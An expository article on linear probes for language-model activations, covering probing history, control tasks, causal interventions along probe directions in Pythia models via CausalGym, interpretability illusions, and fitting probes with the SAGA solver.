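# Linear probes in language models: finding feature directions and intervening along them

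## What a linear probe is and why it became the usual way to look for features

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to predict some property of the network's input. For a language model, the property can be grammatical (whether the subject of a sentence is singular), semantic (whether a review is favourable) or anything else for which someone has labels. The network's weights stay fixed while the classifier trains. If the classifier does well on text it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about the property that a weighted sum of them can extract.

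The weights in that sum form a vector, which defines a direction in the space of activations. Much of the current interest in linear probes comes from this direction, because researchers can move a model's activations along it and see whether the output changes.

### Activations, the residual stream and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers for each token at each layer. Each vector, called a hidden activation, usually has hundreds or thousands of entries. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark for methods that look for features, uses the example phrase "The author near the senators". For this phrase, a model with 24 layers computes 24 hidden activations for "author" and another 24 for "senators".

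In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, these vectors build on one another. Each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result to it. Arora and colleagues take this description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) and infer that information from the input can affect the output only if, at every layer, it is present in the residual stream of at least one token. For example, after "The author near the senators" the next word should be "is" and not "are", even though the nearest noun is plural. A model that gets this right must carry the fact that "author" is singular from that token to the last one, where it predicts the next word.

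Subject number is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the model may represent. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) describe the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in the activation space. For number, this would mean that changing "author" to "authors" moves the activation in roughly the same direction as changing "senator" to "senators". Park and colleagues connect the hypothesis to two practices, measuring a concept with a linear probe and controlling the model by intervening along the concept's direction, and report finding such directions in LLaMA-2.

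If the hypothesis is right, a probe's weight vector would be interesting in itself, because a good probe for number should come close to the direction that represents number in the model. If number has no such direction, a probe may still score well by adding up many weak clues, but its weight vector need not correspond to anything the model computes with.

### The softmax probe, and why two classes leave one direction

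Write f(x) for the hidden activation that the model computes for input x at some chosen layer and token. The standard linear probe turns it into a probability for each class y:

q(y | x) = softmax(A·f(x) + b)

The matrix A has one row of weights per class, and b has one number per class. The score for a class is the dot product of its row with the activation, plus its entry of b. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive probabilities that add up to one. Fitting the probe means choosing A and b so that the correct labels in the training data get high probability.

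With two classes, say 1 for singular and 2 for plural, this simplifies. Let h stand for f(x), and let a₁ and a₂ be the two rows of A. Then

q(1 | x) = exp(a₁·h + b₁) / [exp(a₁·h + b₁) + exp(a₂·h + b₂)]

and dividing top and bottom by exp(a₁·h + b₁) gives

q(1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + c))), where w = a₁ − a₂ and c = b₁ − b₂.

The two rows have dropped out and only their difference w remains. This is ordinary logistic regression. The quantity w·h + c is the logarithm of the odds that the probe gives to "singular", and c does no more than set the threshold. (The same thing happens with more classes: adding one vector to every row of A changes no probability, so only differences between rows ever matter.)

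Suppose the activations are two-dimensional, and let a₁ = (1, 0.5), a₂ = (0, 1.5), and both entries of b be zero. For the activation h = (2, 1), the scores are 2.5 and 1.5, and the probability of "singular" is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 0.73. Moving the activation to (5, 4) raises the scores to 7 and 6, but their difference is still 1, so the probability is still 0.73. It doesn't change because the move is at right angles to w = (1, −1), and the same is true of any move at right angles to w, however long. Scaling w to length one gives the probe direction, (0.71, −0.71). A two-class probe's output depends only on the activation's position along this direction.

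### How probing spread

*Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's 2021 review of the field, traces the method to two 2015 papers, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. Both used classifiers trained on fixed word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties the vectors held. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a neural translation system. They wanted to know what syntax such a system had learned by itself, since neural translation had replaced systems with explicit rules or trees.

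Several groups arrived at much the same design in 2016. *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) proposed diagnosing sentence vectors with simple classification tasks on carefully constructed sets of sentences. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) tested whether sentence vectors encode the sentence's length, the presence of a given word, and the order of two words. The classifier in the second paper had a hidden layer, so it was not strictly a linear probe.

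The name and the linear form owe a lot to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), a paper on image classifiers. They compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In one classifier, ResNet-50, they fitted a separate linear probe to the output of each block of layers to predict the image's class. The probes' error on held-out images was 0.99 at the raw input, 0.87 after the fourth block, 0.57 after the twelfth and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last.

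A layer can't add information about the image that its input lacked, but it can put that information into a form that a linear probe can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a picture of a lion. A printout of the image file's bytes holds all the information that the picture does, but only someone looking at the picture would recognize the lion in time to run away. The probe's error can therefore fall steadily from layer to layer while the total amount of information shrinks.

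*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) did the most to standardise the method for language. The researchers built ten probing tasks from a corpus of books, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 more for testing, and balanced the classes so that guessing would not help. In the subject number task, no subject noun in the test set occurred as a subject in the training set, so a classifier could not simply learn a list of plural nouns. They ran the tasks on sentence vectors from three kinds of encoder, trained in several ways or not trained at all. The table shows some of their results for subject number. Its last four rows all use a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions and keeps the largest value in each dimension. The multilayer perceptron is a small neural network with a hidden layer, which can pick up non-linear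 patterns.

| Sentence vector | Logistic regression (%) | Multilayer perceptron (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess one class) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Average of the word vectors | 81.9 | 82.1 |
| Recurrent encoder, untrained | 84.6 | 85.8 |
| Recurrent encoder, trained to reproduce its input | 85.0 | 87.0 |
| Recurrent encoder, trained on English–French translation | 88.1 | 90.3 |
| Recurrent encoder, trained to output parse trees | 91.8 | 95.1 |

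The linear classifier stays within about three points of the more powerful one throughout. Results were similar on most of the other tasks, and Conneau and colleagues took this as a sign that a linear readout can recover most linguistic properties. For the translation encoder, the linear classifier fell clearly behind only on predicting the depth of the parse tree and detecting two subtle kinds of tampering with the sentence.

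But the baselines matter as much as the best scores. A plain average of word vectors gets 81.9%, even though it ignores word order and so can't tell which noun is the subject. Conneau and colleagues found that this is because the subject's number (singular or plural) is also the most common number in the sentence in 75.9% of the test sentences. An encoder with random weights gets 84.6%, and training on two million translated sentences adds 3.5 points. The highest scores are also uncertain, because the labels came from an automatic parser that was right on 88% of the 200 sentences one of the researchers checked by hand. The encoder trained to output parse trees scores above 88%, probably because it had learned from the same parser and made the same mistakes.

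By 2019, researchers were applying the method to large pretrained models. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) probed the word-level vectors of four of them with a wide set of tasks about sentence structure. The models did well on syntax, but on semantic tasks they were only slightly better than word vectors that ignore context. A companion study, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), examined where each kind of information became available in BERT, a transformer from Google. It gave a classifier the layers up to a given depth and recorded how much each additional layer helped. Parts of speech came first, then constituents and dependencies, then semantic roles, and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing), the same order in which engineers used to chain together separate programs for these tasks.

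### What made the method attractive

All of these studies prevented the probe's training from changing the model's representations to suit the task. Alain and Bengio blocked the probe's training signal from reaching the network, and Tenney, Das and Pavlick froze BERT's weights. A good score therefore had to come from information already in the representations or from what the probe itself learned.

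Training a linear probe also requires only vectors and labels. Researchers don't need to know how the model produced the vectors, so Conneau and colleagues could run the same set of tasks on recurrent and convolutional encoders. A probe can test for any property that somebody has annotated, but someone has to think of the property first, which Belinkov counts among the method's limitations. Research then tends to focus on the properties covered by existing datasets, many of which are only in English, and researchers miss features that nobody has named.

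Fitting a linear probe also takes little compute. The loss for a linear softmax classifier is convex in the weights, so the fitting procedure can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Researchers still have to choose settings, such as how strongly to penalise large weights, but two researchers with the same data, the same settings and a competent solver will get practically the same probe. If the classifier were a deep network, part of any difference between two scores might come from randomness in training.

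Probe scores can also be compared with each other. The error curve for ResNet-50 and the ordering of tasks in BERT both depend on comparing one layer with the next, and the table above depends on comparing one encoder with another. It proved harder to determine whether accuracies are comparable in this way.

In a 2022 review, Belinkov called probing classifiers "one of the prominent methodologies" for analysing language models. Arora and colleagues cite that review for a stronger claim, that linear probes have been the dominant way to find features in neural representations of language. In 2019, classifiers with hidden layers were still at least as popular as linear probes, so the stronger claim fits later years better. Linear probes had an advantage once researchers wanted a direction to intervene along, because a classifier with a hidden layer has no single weight vector.

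Since then, the sparse autoencoder has become a serious competitor. This network learns a large collection of directions from activations without any labels, so researchers don't have to name a property in advance. They still study probes, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) appeared as recently as August 2026. But continued study doesn't show that probes are still dominant, so it is safer to call the linear probe a standard tool today than the dominant one. It remains the obvious method to try first for a property that already has labels.

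### Does the probe do the work?

A probe is a trained model, so given enough examples it may learn the task from them instead of finding the answer in the activations. Researchers knew this before 2019 and compared their results with those from random networks, but *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) was the first systematic study of the problem.

Hewitt and Liang gave the probe a second task, the control task, in which linguistic knowledge doesn't help. Part-of-speech tagging in their dataset uses 45 tags. For the control task, they drew one of these tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and used it for every occurrence of that word, so "the" might always be tagged as a verb. A probe can only succeed at this by identifying the word from its activation and memorising its arbitrary tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its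 accuracy on part-of-speech tagging minus its accuracy on the control task.

They trained probes on about 40,000 sentences, using the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A perceptron with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The perceptron was far better at memorising, so its 0.1-point advantage on the real tags may not be due to ELMo. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of perceptron did slightly better on the arbitrary version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

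This result favoured linear probes, but the linear probe still memorised a lot, reaching 71.2% accuracy on random tags. When Hewitt and Liang restricted its weight matrix to rank 10, which leaves it fewer independent directions to use, accuracy fell to 64.0% on the random tags but only to 97.0% on the real ones. Dropout, then the most popular way to keep a probe simple, did not reliably make the perceptrons more selective.

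Their comparison of layers shows that ranking layers by accuracy alone can mislead. Probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). One explanation they offer is that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe on any task where the answer depends heavily on the word.

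Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probes need controls but objected to these control tasks. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task, so the ideal solution is a lookup table, and the task resembles no natural language. They also thought it was a mistake to prefer simple probes, because anyone who wants to know how much information the activations hold should use the most powerful probe available. That is correct for measuring total information, but searching for directions is a different problem. As the lion example suggests, the total information in a layer is a poor guide to which parts of it are in a form that later layers can easily use. Belinkov adds that control tasks test whether a probe has memorised words, and that it is less clear what the equivalent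 would be for a property of whole sentences.

### Readable but not used

Even if a linear probe is selective and reads subject number almost perfectly from a model's middle layers, the model may not use that information. Belinkov regards this as a main limitation of the method. Researchers train the probe after the model, on a different task, and score it without using the model's output, so the score establishes only a correlation between activations and labels. Tenney, Das and Pavlick gave the same warning about their results on BERT, and added that a probe's failure to find information does not prove the information is absent.

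Adi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of eight length ranges a sentence fell into, using only a vector that represented the sentence. With one method, which averaged the sentence's word vectors, the classifier was right 45% to 65% of the time, compared with about 20% for always guessing the most common range. Replacing every word with a random one hardly lowered the score, so the classifier had apparently found a side effect of averaging. The entries of word vectors scatter around zero, so the more vectors are averaged, the more their entries cancel and the closer the result is to zero. This makes sentence length readable from the averaged vector, though nobody designed the vector to encode it and a system that takes the vector as input may well ignore that information.

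Belinkov describes direct evidence that trained networks behave this way too. He, Ravichander and Hovy trained models on data where a certain property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes still learned to predict the property from the models' representations.

A better probe cannot close this gap, because the missing fact concerns the model's behaviour. Researchers can find it by changing the activation and looking at the output. If a direction carries the number of the subject and the model relies on it, then changing the activation along that direction should change the verb. If the verb stays the same, the probe has found a direction the model does not use, at least at that layer and token. By 2021 several groups had used probes in experiments of this kind. Some concluded that probes find features that models use, and others that they often do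 not.

A two-class probe is well suited to such a test because it gives a single direction. Arora and colleagues run a model on "The author near the senators" and replace the activation's component along the probe direction with the component from "The authors near the senators". They leave the rest of the activation unchanged and measure how far the model's preference shifts from "is" to "are".

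## Subject number in Pythia: turning a probe's weights into an intervention

The CausalGym experiments use Pythia, a family of ten language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. EleutherAI trained them all on the same text in the same order, so differences between them mostly reflect size. Arora and colleagues tested the nine smallest. Even the largest of these is small by present standards, but those with at least 70 million parameters choose the right verb in at least 94% of the test sentences, so there is a working mechanism to look for.

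### Building the sentence pairs

CausalGym takes its sentences from SyntaxGym, an older collection of tests of grammatical knowledge. SyntaxGym's test of number agreement presents each item in four versions, two of them ungrammatical, such as "The author near the senators are good". It checks whether a model gives the correct verb the higher probability. Arora and colleagues wanted to study how a model uses the subject to predict the verb. They needed only grammatical sentences for this, but many more than SyntaxGym's test suites provide, since each suite has fewer than 50 items.

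They therefore turned the frame of the test into a template:

The [subject] [preposition] the [second noun] → [verb]

Words from all the items went into the slots, so that any subject can combine with any preposition and any second noun. The researchers removed by hand the options that would have made doubtful sentences. To make a pair, the procedure assigns singular to one sentence and plural to the other, draws a subject and a verb to match each, and then draws one preposition and one second noun for both. For example:

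- base input: "The author near the senators", where the next word should be "is"
- source input: "The authors near the senators", where the next word should be "are"

The base input is the sentence whose processing the experiment changes, and the source input supplies the replacement value. The second noun is there as a distractor. It is the same in both sentences, so it can't explain a difference between them. (As the paper describes the sampling, the two subjects need not be forms of the same noun, although in its printed examples they are.)

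The training set has 200 pairs, each included a second time with base and source exchanged, for a total of 400. The probe trains only on the base sentences, and the exchange makes exactly half of these singular and half plural. The evaluation set has 50 pairs, doubled to 100 in the same way, and the procedure draws again whenever a sentence already occurs in the training set. But both sets fill their slots from the same word lists, so a good result applies to new combinations of familiar words and is weaker evidence about nouns that were not in the probe's training data.

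### One probe for each layer and slot

The experiment reads activations from the residual stream after a given layer has added its result. It reads them at the last token of a given slot in the sentence, because two words in the same slot may split into different numbers of tokens. Each combination of layer and slot gets its own probe. Both sentences open with "The", and Pythia processes text from left to right, so their activations at that word are identical and a probe there can do no better than chance.

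Each probe is trained on 400 activations f(b), each labeled "is" or "are". The solver, SAGA, isn't given the source sentences as replacements, the probabilities that Pythia assigns to "is" and "are", or anything computed in later layers. So if the resulting direction changes Pythia's verb, the training can't have selected it for that effect.

Fitting each probe does not use the model's behaviour, but Arora and colleagues chose the type of penalty on the weights, and whether to include a bias term, by comparing how strongly the resulting directions changed the output of the three smallest models. They used separate development sentences for this comparison.

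### Swapping one component

Let a be the probe direction, f(b) the activation for the base input and f(s) the activation for the source input at the same layer and slot. The intervention replaces f(b) with

f\*(b, s) = f(b) + (f(s)·a − f(b)·a) a

The dot product f(b)·a is a number giving the base activation's position along the direction a, and f(s)·a gives the source activation's position. Subtracting the first from the second gives how far the base has to move to reach the source's position. Multiplying this difference by a turns it into a vector, and adding that vector to f(b) moves the base activation to the source's position along a.

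A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Take a = (0.8, 0.6), f(b) = (3, 1) and f(s) = (−1, 2).

1. The base's position is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3.0.
2. The source's position is −1 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 0.4.
3. The difference is 0.4 − 3.0 = −2.6.
4. The shift is −2.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−2.08, −1.56).
5. The new activation is (3, 1) + (−2.08, −1.56) = (0.92, −0.56).

The new activation takes only its component along a from the source. Its position along a is 0.92 × 0.8 − 0.56 × 0.6 = 0.4, the same as the source's. Along the perpendicular direction, (−0.6, 0.8), its position is −1.0, the same as the base's, whereas the source's is 2.2.

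*What is DAS doing?*, a set of research notes on a related method, writes the same operation as (I − P)f(b) + P f(s), where the matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along a. In the example, the base activation splits into 3.0 × a = (2.4, 1.8) and a remainder of (0.6, −0.8). The intervention keeps the remainder and adds the source's part along a, 0.4 × a = (0.32, 0.24), which again gives (0.92, −0.56).

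Each activation in Pythia-70m has 512 entries, so the swap changes one component and leaves the 511 perpendicular to it unchanged. The activations at the layer's other tokens also stay the same. The model then runs its remaining layers from the altered state and produces probabilities for the next word.

### Why the direction needs length one

The formula only performs a swap if a has length one. Suppose someone uses a vector of length c instead, which is c times the length-one vector a. Then

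(f(s)·ca − f(b)·ca) ca = c² (f(s)·a − f(b)·a) a

because the vector enters once in the dot products and again in the multiplication at the end. With c = 2, the shift in the example is four times as long, −10.4 instead of −2.6, and the activation lands at −7.4 along a when the source's position is 0.4. With c = 0.5, it covers only a quarter of the distance and stops at 2.35.

A fitted probe's weight vector generally doesn't have length one. Its length reflects how steeply the probe's confidence rises along the direction, which depends heavily on the penalty on the weights. The swap therefore requires either dividing the vector by its length first or using the general projection formula, which for a single direction is (h·a / a·a) a and gives the same result whatever the length of a.

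Arora and colleagues give the formula without a condition on a, and they don't mention this rescaling in the paper. They ran the swaps with pyvene, a software library for interventions on neural networks. Stanford NLP's documentation page *pyvene.models.layers* describes the layer that holds the directions as "a linear transformation with orthogonal initialization", which means that a single direction starts with a length of one. But this doesn't constrain a vector that someone puts in later, so the documentation alone doesn't show where CausalGym rescales a probe's weights.

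The results make it very likely that the weight vectors are rescaled somewhere. The probes for larger models have very large penalties (coefficients of 10⁴ to 10⁷), which should leave weight vectors whose lengths are far from one and differ from layer to layer. Without rescaling, the shifts would be the wrong size nearly everywhere, and the scores below would be unlikely to fall just under those for replacing the whole activation, as they do in all nine models.

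The formula doesn't include the probe's bias, written here as β to distinguish it from the base input b. The probe's score for an activation h is w·h + β, and a swap needs only the difference between two scores, so β cancels: (w·f(s) + β) − (w·f(b) + β) = w·f(s) − w·f(b). The swap doesn't need the threshold that the bias sets, because its target value comes from an actual plural sentence. The bias can still affect the swap indirectly, since fitting a probe without one may produce different weights.

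### Measuring the effect

To measure how far a swap moves the model from "is" towards "are", Arora and colleagues use the log odds-ratio. Write p for the original model's probabilities and p\* for those after the intervention. With y_b as the base answer ("is") and y_s as the source answer ("are"), the measure is

log [ p(y_b) / p(y_s) × p\*(y_s) / p\*(y_b) ]

The first fraction is the odds in favour of the base answer before the swap, and the second is the odds in favour of the source answer after it.

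Suppose Pythia first gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and "are" 0.1, so the odds for "is" are 6. After the swap, it gives "are" 0.3 and "is" 0.2, so the odds for "are" are 1.5. The product of the two odds is 9, and its natural logarithm is about 2.2. If the swap had changed nothing, the odds would multiply to 1 and the logarithm would be 0. A negative value means the swap made the base answer even more likely relative to the source answer.

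The measure is graded, so a swap can raise the score without changing which verb is more probable. In the example, the more probable verb changes once the value passes log 6, about 1.8. If the model had started with odds of 100 to 1, the same 2.2 would leave "is" much more probable. A log odds-ratio also depends only on the two verbs. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.002 after the swap would give the same 2.2 as 0.3 and 0.2, though almost all the probability would then be on other words. A high score therefore can't rule out that an intervention has damaged the prediction in other ways.

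For each layer, the researchers average the measure at each slot over the 100 evaluation pairs and keep the highest average. They then average these values over all layers. They include every layer because the subject's number must be present at some token in each one to reach the verb.

### How the probe does against full replacement

A natural comparison is to replace the whole activation, so that f\*(b, s) = f(s). This copies everything in the source's activation at that layer and token, including any information about number that the probe direction misses. The table gives the scores for number agreement with a prepositional phrase, the task followed here. For models above 70 million parameters, Arora and colleagues fitted two probes with different penalties, and the table shows the one with the higher score. Choosing between them after the evaluation slightly inflates the probe's reported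 score.

| Pythia model | Correct verb (%) | Probe direction | Full replacement | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14m | 77 | 3.15 | 3.28 | 0.03 |
| 31m | 77 | 3.28 | 3.31 | 0.02 |
| 70m | 100 | 4.66 | 4.96 | 0.01 |
| 160m | 98 | 4.42 | 4.49 | 0.01 |
| 410m | 97 | 4.96 | 5.09 | 0.04 |
| 1b | 94 | 4.78 | 4.91 | 0.03 |
| 1.4b | 99 | 4.94 | 5.11 | 0.01 |
| 2.8b | 97 | 5.69 | 5.92 | 0.00 |
| 6.9b | 99 | 4.16 | 4.56 | 0.01 |

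The probe direction achieves between 91% and 99% of the score for full replacement. In Pythia-70m, a score of 4.66 corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 106, and 4.96 to multiplying them by about 143. This is a strong result for a classifier trained without any information about the model's output. Nearly all of the whole activation's effect on this choice of verb passes through one direction, and the probe found a direction close to it.

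The random directions are a weaker control than they seem, because the base and source usually have almost the same position along a random direction, so the swap barely moves the activation. In 512 dimensions, a random direction accounts for on average 1/512 of the squared distance between two activations, and the typical shift is about 1/23 of the full distance. A score near zero therefore shows that swapping along an arbitrary direction has little effect, but leaves open whether a shift as large as the one along the probe direction would have more.

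Full replacement is also not a strict upper limit. It changes one token at a time, and in the middle layers other tokens may already carry the base sentence's number. Swapping along one direction can sometimes shift the verb further than replacing the whole activation. On a related agreement task, with sentences such as "The guard that the customers hated", the probe direction in Pythia-6.9b scores 6.16 and full replacement scores 5.55.

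### Where gender is readable and where it matters

These scores come from the best slot in each layer, and finding that slot requires the model's output. Probe accuracy would have been a poor guide, as Arora (2024) shows in *Causal Evaluation of Probes*, a short pyvene tutorial. The tutorial uses Pythia-70m and sentences of the form "[name] walked because", which the model should continue with "he" or "she" to match the name.

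Arora started with lists of 100 men's and 100 women's names and kept the single-token names, which left 47 men's and 10 women's. He kept only the pairs for which Pythia already favoured the right pronoun in both sentences. He fitted a logistic regression on 100 training pairs at each token in each of the model's six layers. At the same places, he trained a direction by distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find the direction along which swapping in the source's component best produces the source's answer. He tested on 50 further pairs.

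The first number in each cell below is the probe's accuracy in percent. The second is the percentage of pairs in which swapping along the DAS direction made the source's pronoun more probable than the base's. Layers are numbered from 1.

| Layer | Name | "walked" | "because" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 / 98 | 99 / 0 | 88 / 0 |
| 2 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 0 | 96 / 0 |
| 3 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 16 | 100 / 10 |
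| 4 | 100 / 52 | 100 / 6 | 100 / 10 |
| 5 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 98 |
| 6 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 98 |

From the third layer on, the probe has perfect accuracy at all three tokens. The swaps work at the name in the first three layers and at "because" in the last two. In between, gender seems to be spread over several tokens, and changing any one of them often isn't enough. The name stops mattering after the fourth layer, which the probe accuracies alone don't show.

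The effect after the sixth layer has to be zero, because Pythia predicts the next word from the activation at the last token and no later layer uses the activation at the name. A probe still finds gender at the name with 100% accuracy, but changing it there can't affect the pronoun. After the fifth layer, one remaining layer could still copy gender from the name. The zero there indicates that it doesn't, presumably since the token "because" already carries the information.

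The probe accuracies may also be unreliable. With only 57 names, the same ones recur in training and testing, and a probe with 512 weights could learn at the name's own token which names go with "he". The intermediate values for the swaps may be too low, because the tutorial trained DAS with a learning rate that proved too small when CausalGym compared several on this model. Neither problem explains why probe accuracy stays at 100% where swaps have no effect.

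The tutorial reports causal effects only for the DAS directions. It shows where a change along some direction can flip the pronoun, but not whether a change along the probe's own direction would do so. CausalGym tests the probe's direction on the same kind of sentence. In Pythia-70m, the probe direction scores 2.95 on the gender task and full replacement scores 2.99. The probe's direction therefore works very well in this model at the right tokens, even though the probe's accuracy can't be used to identify those tokens. In Pythia-1b, the probe direction scores 2.43 and full replacement scores 3.85, so a probe's near-perfect result on number agreement doesn't carry over to every feature.

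### What a successful swap establishes

When the swap changes the model's prediction from "is" to "are", we know that the later layers respond to the activation's position along the probe direction at that layer and token, which we could not learn from the probe's accuracy.

A successful swap doesn't show that the probe has found exactly the direction the model uses, because a direction that is clearly off can still produce most of the effect. Suppose singular and plural activations differ only along a direction u, which the later layers read, and the probe direction is at an angle of 30° to u. The swap then moves the activation along u by cos² 30°, or 75%, of the distance between base and source.

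Even a successful intervention leaves some doubt about what the direction represents. At the last token before the verb, the subject is plural in exactly the sentences where the next word is "are", so a swap along a direction for either feature would produce "are". One way to separate them would be to test the direction from this task where number affects a different word, such as "himself" or "themselves". CausalGym has tasks with those words, but it fits new directions for each task.

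A more basic objection is that swapping along a direction can produce the expected output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* and called it an interpretability illusion.

A tiny network shows how this can arise. It computes three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), from an input x, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The second number is always zero in normal use, so the output is x and comes entirely from the third. The first number also equals x but doesn't affect the output.

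Suppose we now swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), with x = 1 for the base and x = 5 for the source. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for the source. But the swap doesn't change the third number, the only one that normally carries x to the output. The output changes because the swap activates the second number, which is normally inactive. The size of that activation comes from the difference between base and source in the first number, which tracks x but has no effect on the output.

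Makelov and colleagues reported such cases in real models, on tasks that involved completing a sentence with the right person's name and recalling facts. In the name task, swapping along one direction inside a feed-forward layer (a part of each transformer layer that processes every token separately) changed the answer. Most of this effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, which would not happen if the model normally relied on the remaining part. They also gave an example of a swap that works for the right reason, along a direction in the residual stream.

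Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The group included Arora and Potts from CausalGym and the main developer of DAS, so they were defending their own methods. They objected that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can also include intuitive and desirable explanations. They also attributed the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their directions.

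The first objection does count against the definition, but the tiny network still shows that an intervention can produce the right output without using the model's usual pathway. How much this matters depends on how one finds the direction. DAS is trained on the model's output, so it will use a dormant pathway if doing so lowers its loss. Training a linear probe doesn't reward this. If the probe has a bias term and a penalty on its weights, it gives zero weight to any activation that stays constant in the training data, because the unpenalized bias can have the same effect.

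In the tiny network, a probe trained to separate small values of x from large ones would weight the first and third numbers equally and ignore the second, which is constant. Its direction is (0.71, 0, 0.71). Swapping along it changes (1, 0, 1) to (5, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5 by the normal route. Half of the probe's weight is on a number that the network doesn't use. This is the usual fault of probes, but it does no harm here. In a real model few quantities are perfectly constant, so using a probe only partly protects against the illusion. Even so, the number-agreement scores are harder to dismiss as an illusion than equally high scores from DAS.

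Changing an activation along a direction that the model normally uses can still produce an unusual activation. After the swap, the activation at "author" has a plural value along the probe direction but otherwise remains that of a singular noun, and perhaps no real sentence produces that combination. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, ask whether interventions in general create activations outside the model's natural range, and whether explanations based on those interventions are still faithful to how the model normally works. For number agreement, full replacement offers some reassurance, because it inserts an activation that Pythia computed for a plural sentence, and its effect on the verb is only slightly larger than the probe's. But similar scores don't prove that the two interventions work in the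 same way inside the model, and for most tokens even full replacement puts a plural activation among neighbouring activations from the singular sentence.

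## Fitting the probe with the SAGA solver

Arora and colleagues fitted their Pythia probes with SAGA (Defazio, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2014), an algorithm for minimising an average of many similar terms. A probe's loss is such an average, with one term per training example. Other solvers can also fit a linear probe, and with a reasonable penalty on the weights, any solver that runs to convergence gives the same direction. Without a penalty, the direction can depend on the solver and when it stops.

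### The loss and its gradient

Let h₁, …, hₙ be the training activations, and let yᵢ be 1 if the subject of sentence i is singular and −1 if it is plural. With labels coded this way, the formula for a two-class probe with weights w and bias β gives the correct label of example i the probability

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + β)))

The logistic loss for the example is −log pᵢ, which is near zero when the probe is confidently right and grows without limit as it becomes confidently wrong. Fitting the probe with an L2 penalty means finding the w and β that minimise

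F(w, β) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + β))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bias stays outside the penalty.

The derivative of log(1 + e⁻ˢ) with respect to s is −1/(1 + eˢ). For s = yᵢ(w·hᵢ + β) this equals −(1 − pᵢ), so the gradient with respect to the weights is

∇F = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ) yᵢ hᵢ + λw

Every example contributes its own activation, multiplied by the probability that the probe gives to the wrong label. Moving against the gradient adds singular activations to w and subtracts plural ones, and the examples that the probe gets most wrong count most. (The gradient for the bias has the same form, with 1 in place of hᵢ and no penalty term.)

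### Full gradients and single examples

Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts this gradient, multiplied by a small step size γ, from the weights. Each step needs the probe's score on every training example. This takes little computation with 400 activations of 512 entries, but with 100,000 training sentences, as in the probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues, the algorithm has to go through all 100,000 vectors for each update to the weights.

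Stochastic gradient descent draws one example at random and uses only that example's gradient. This cuts the computation per step by a factor of n, and the average step over the random draw is the same as the full-gradient step. At the minimum, the full gradient is zero because the examples' contributions cancel, but each contribution is generally not zero. A step based on a single example therefore pushes the weights away from the minimum, and with a constant step size they keep jumping around it.

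Shrinking the steps over time gradually eliminates the jumps, but it also slows progress because the steps become small even when the weights are still far from the minimum. Defazio and colleagues cite this as the reason plain stochastic gradient descent can't match the convergence rate of full gradient descent.

### The SAGA update

SAGA keeps a table with one gradient for each example, computed the last time it drew that example. Write gᵢ for the stored gradient of example i's loss, without the penalty, and ḡ for the average of the whole table. One update goes as follows:

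1. Draw an example j at random, with equal probability for each.
2. Compute the gradient of its loss at the current weights, gⱼ′.
3. Compute v = w − γ(gⱼ′ − gⱼ + ḡ).
4. Put gⱼ′ in the table in place of gⱼ, and add (gⱼ′ − gⱼ)/n to the average.
5. Apply the penalty r by taking as the new weights the vector u that minimises r(u) + ‖u − v‖²/(2γ).

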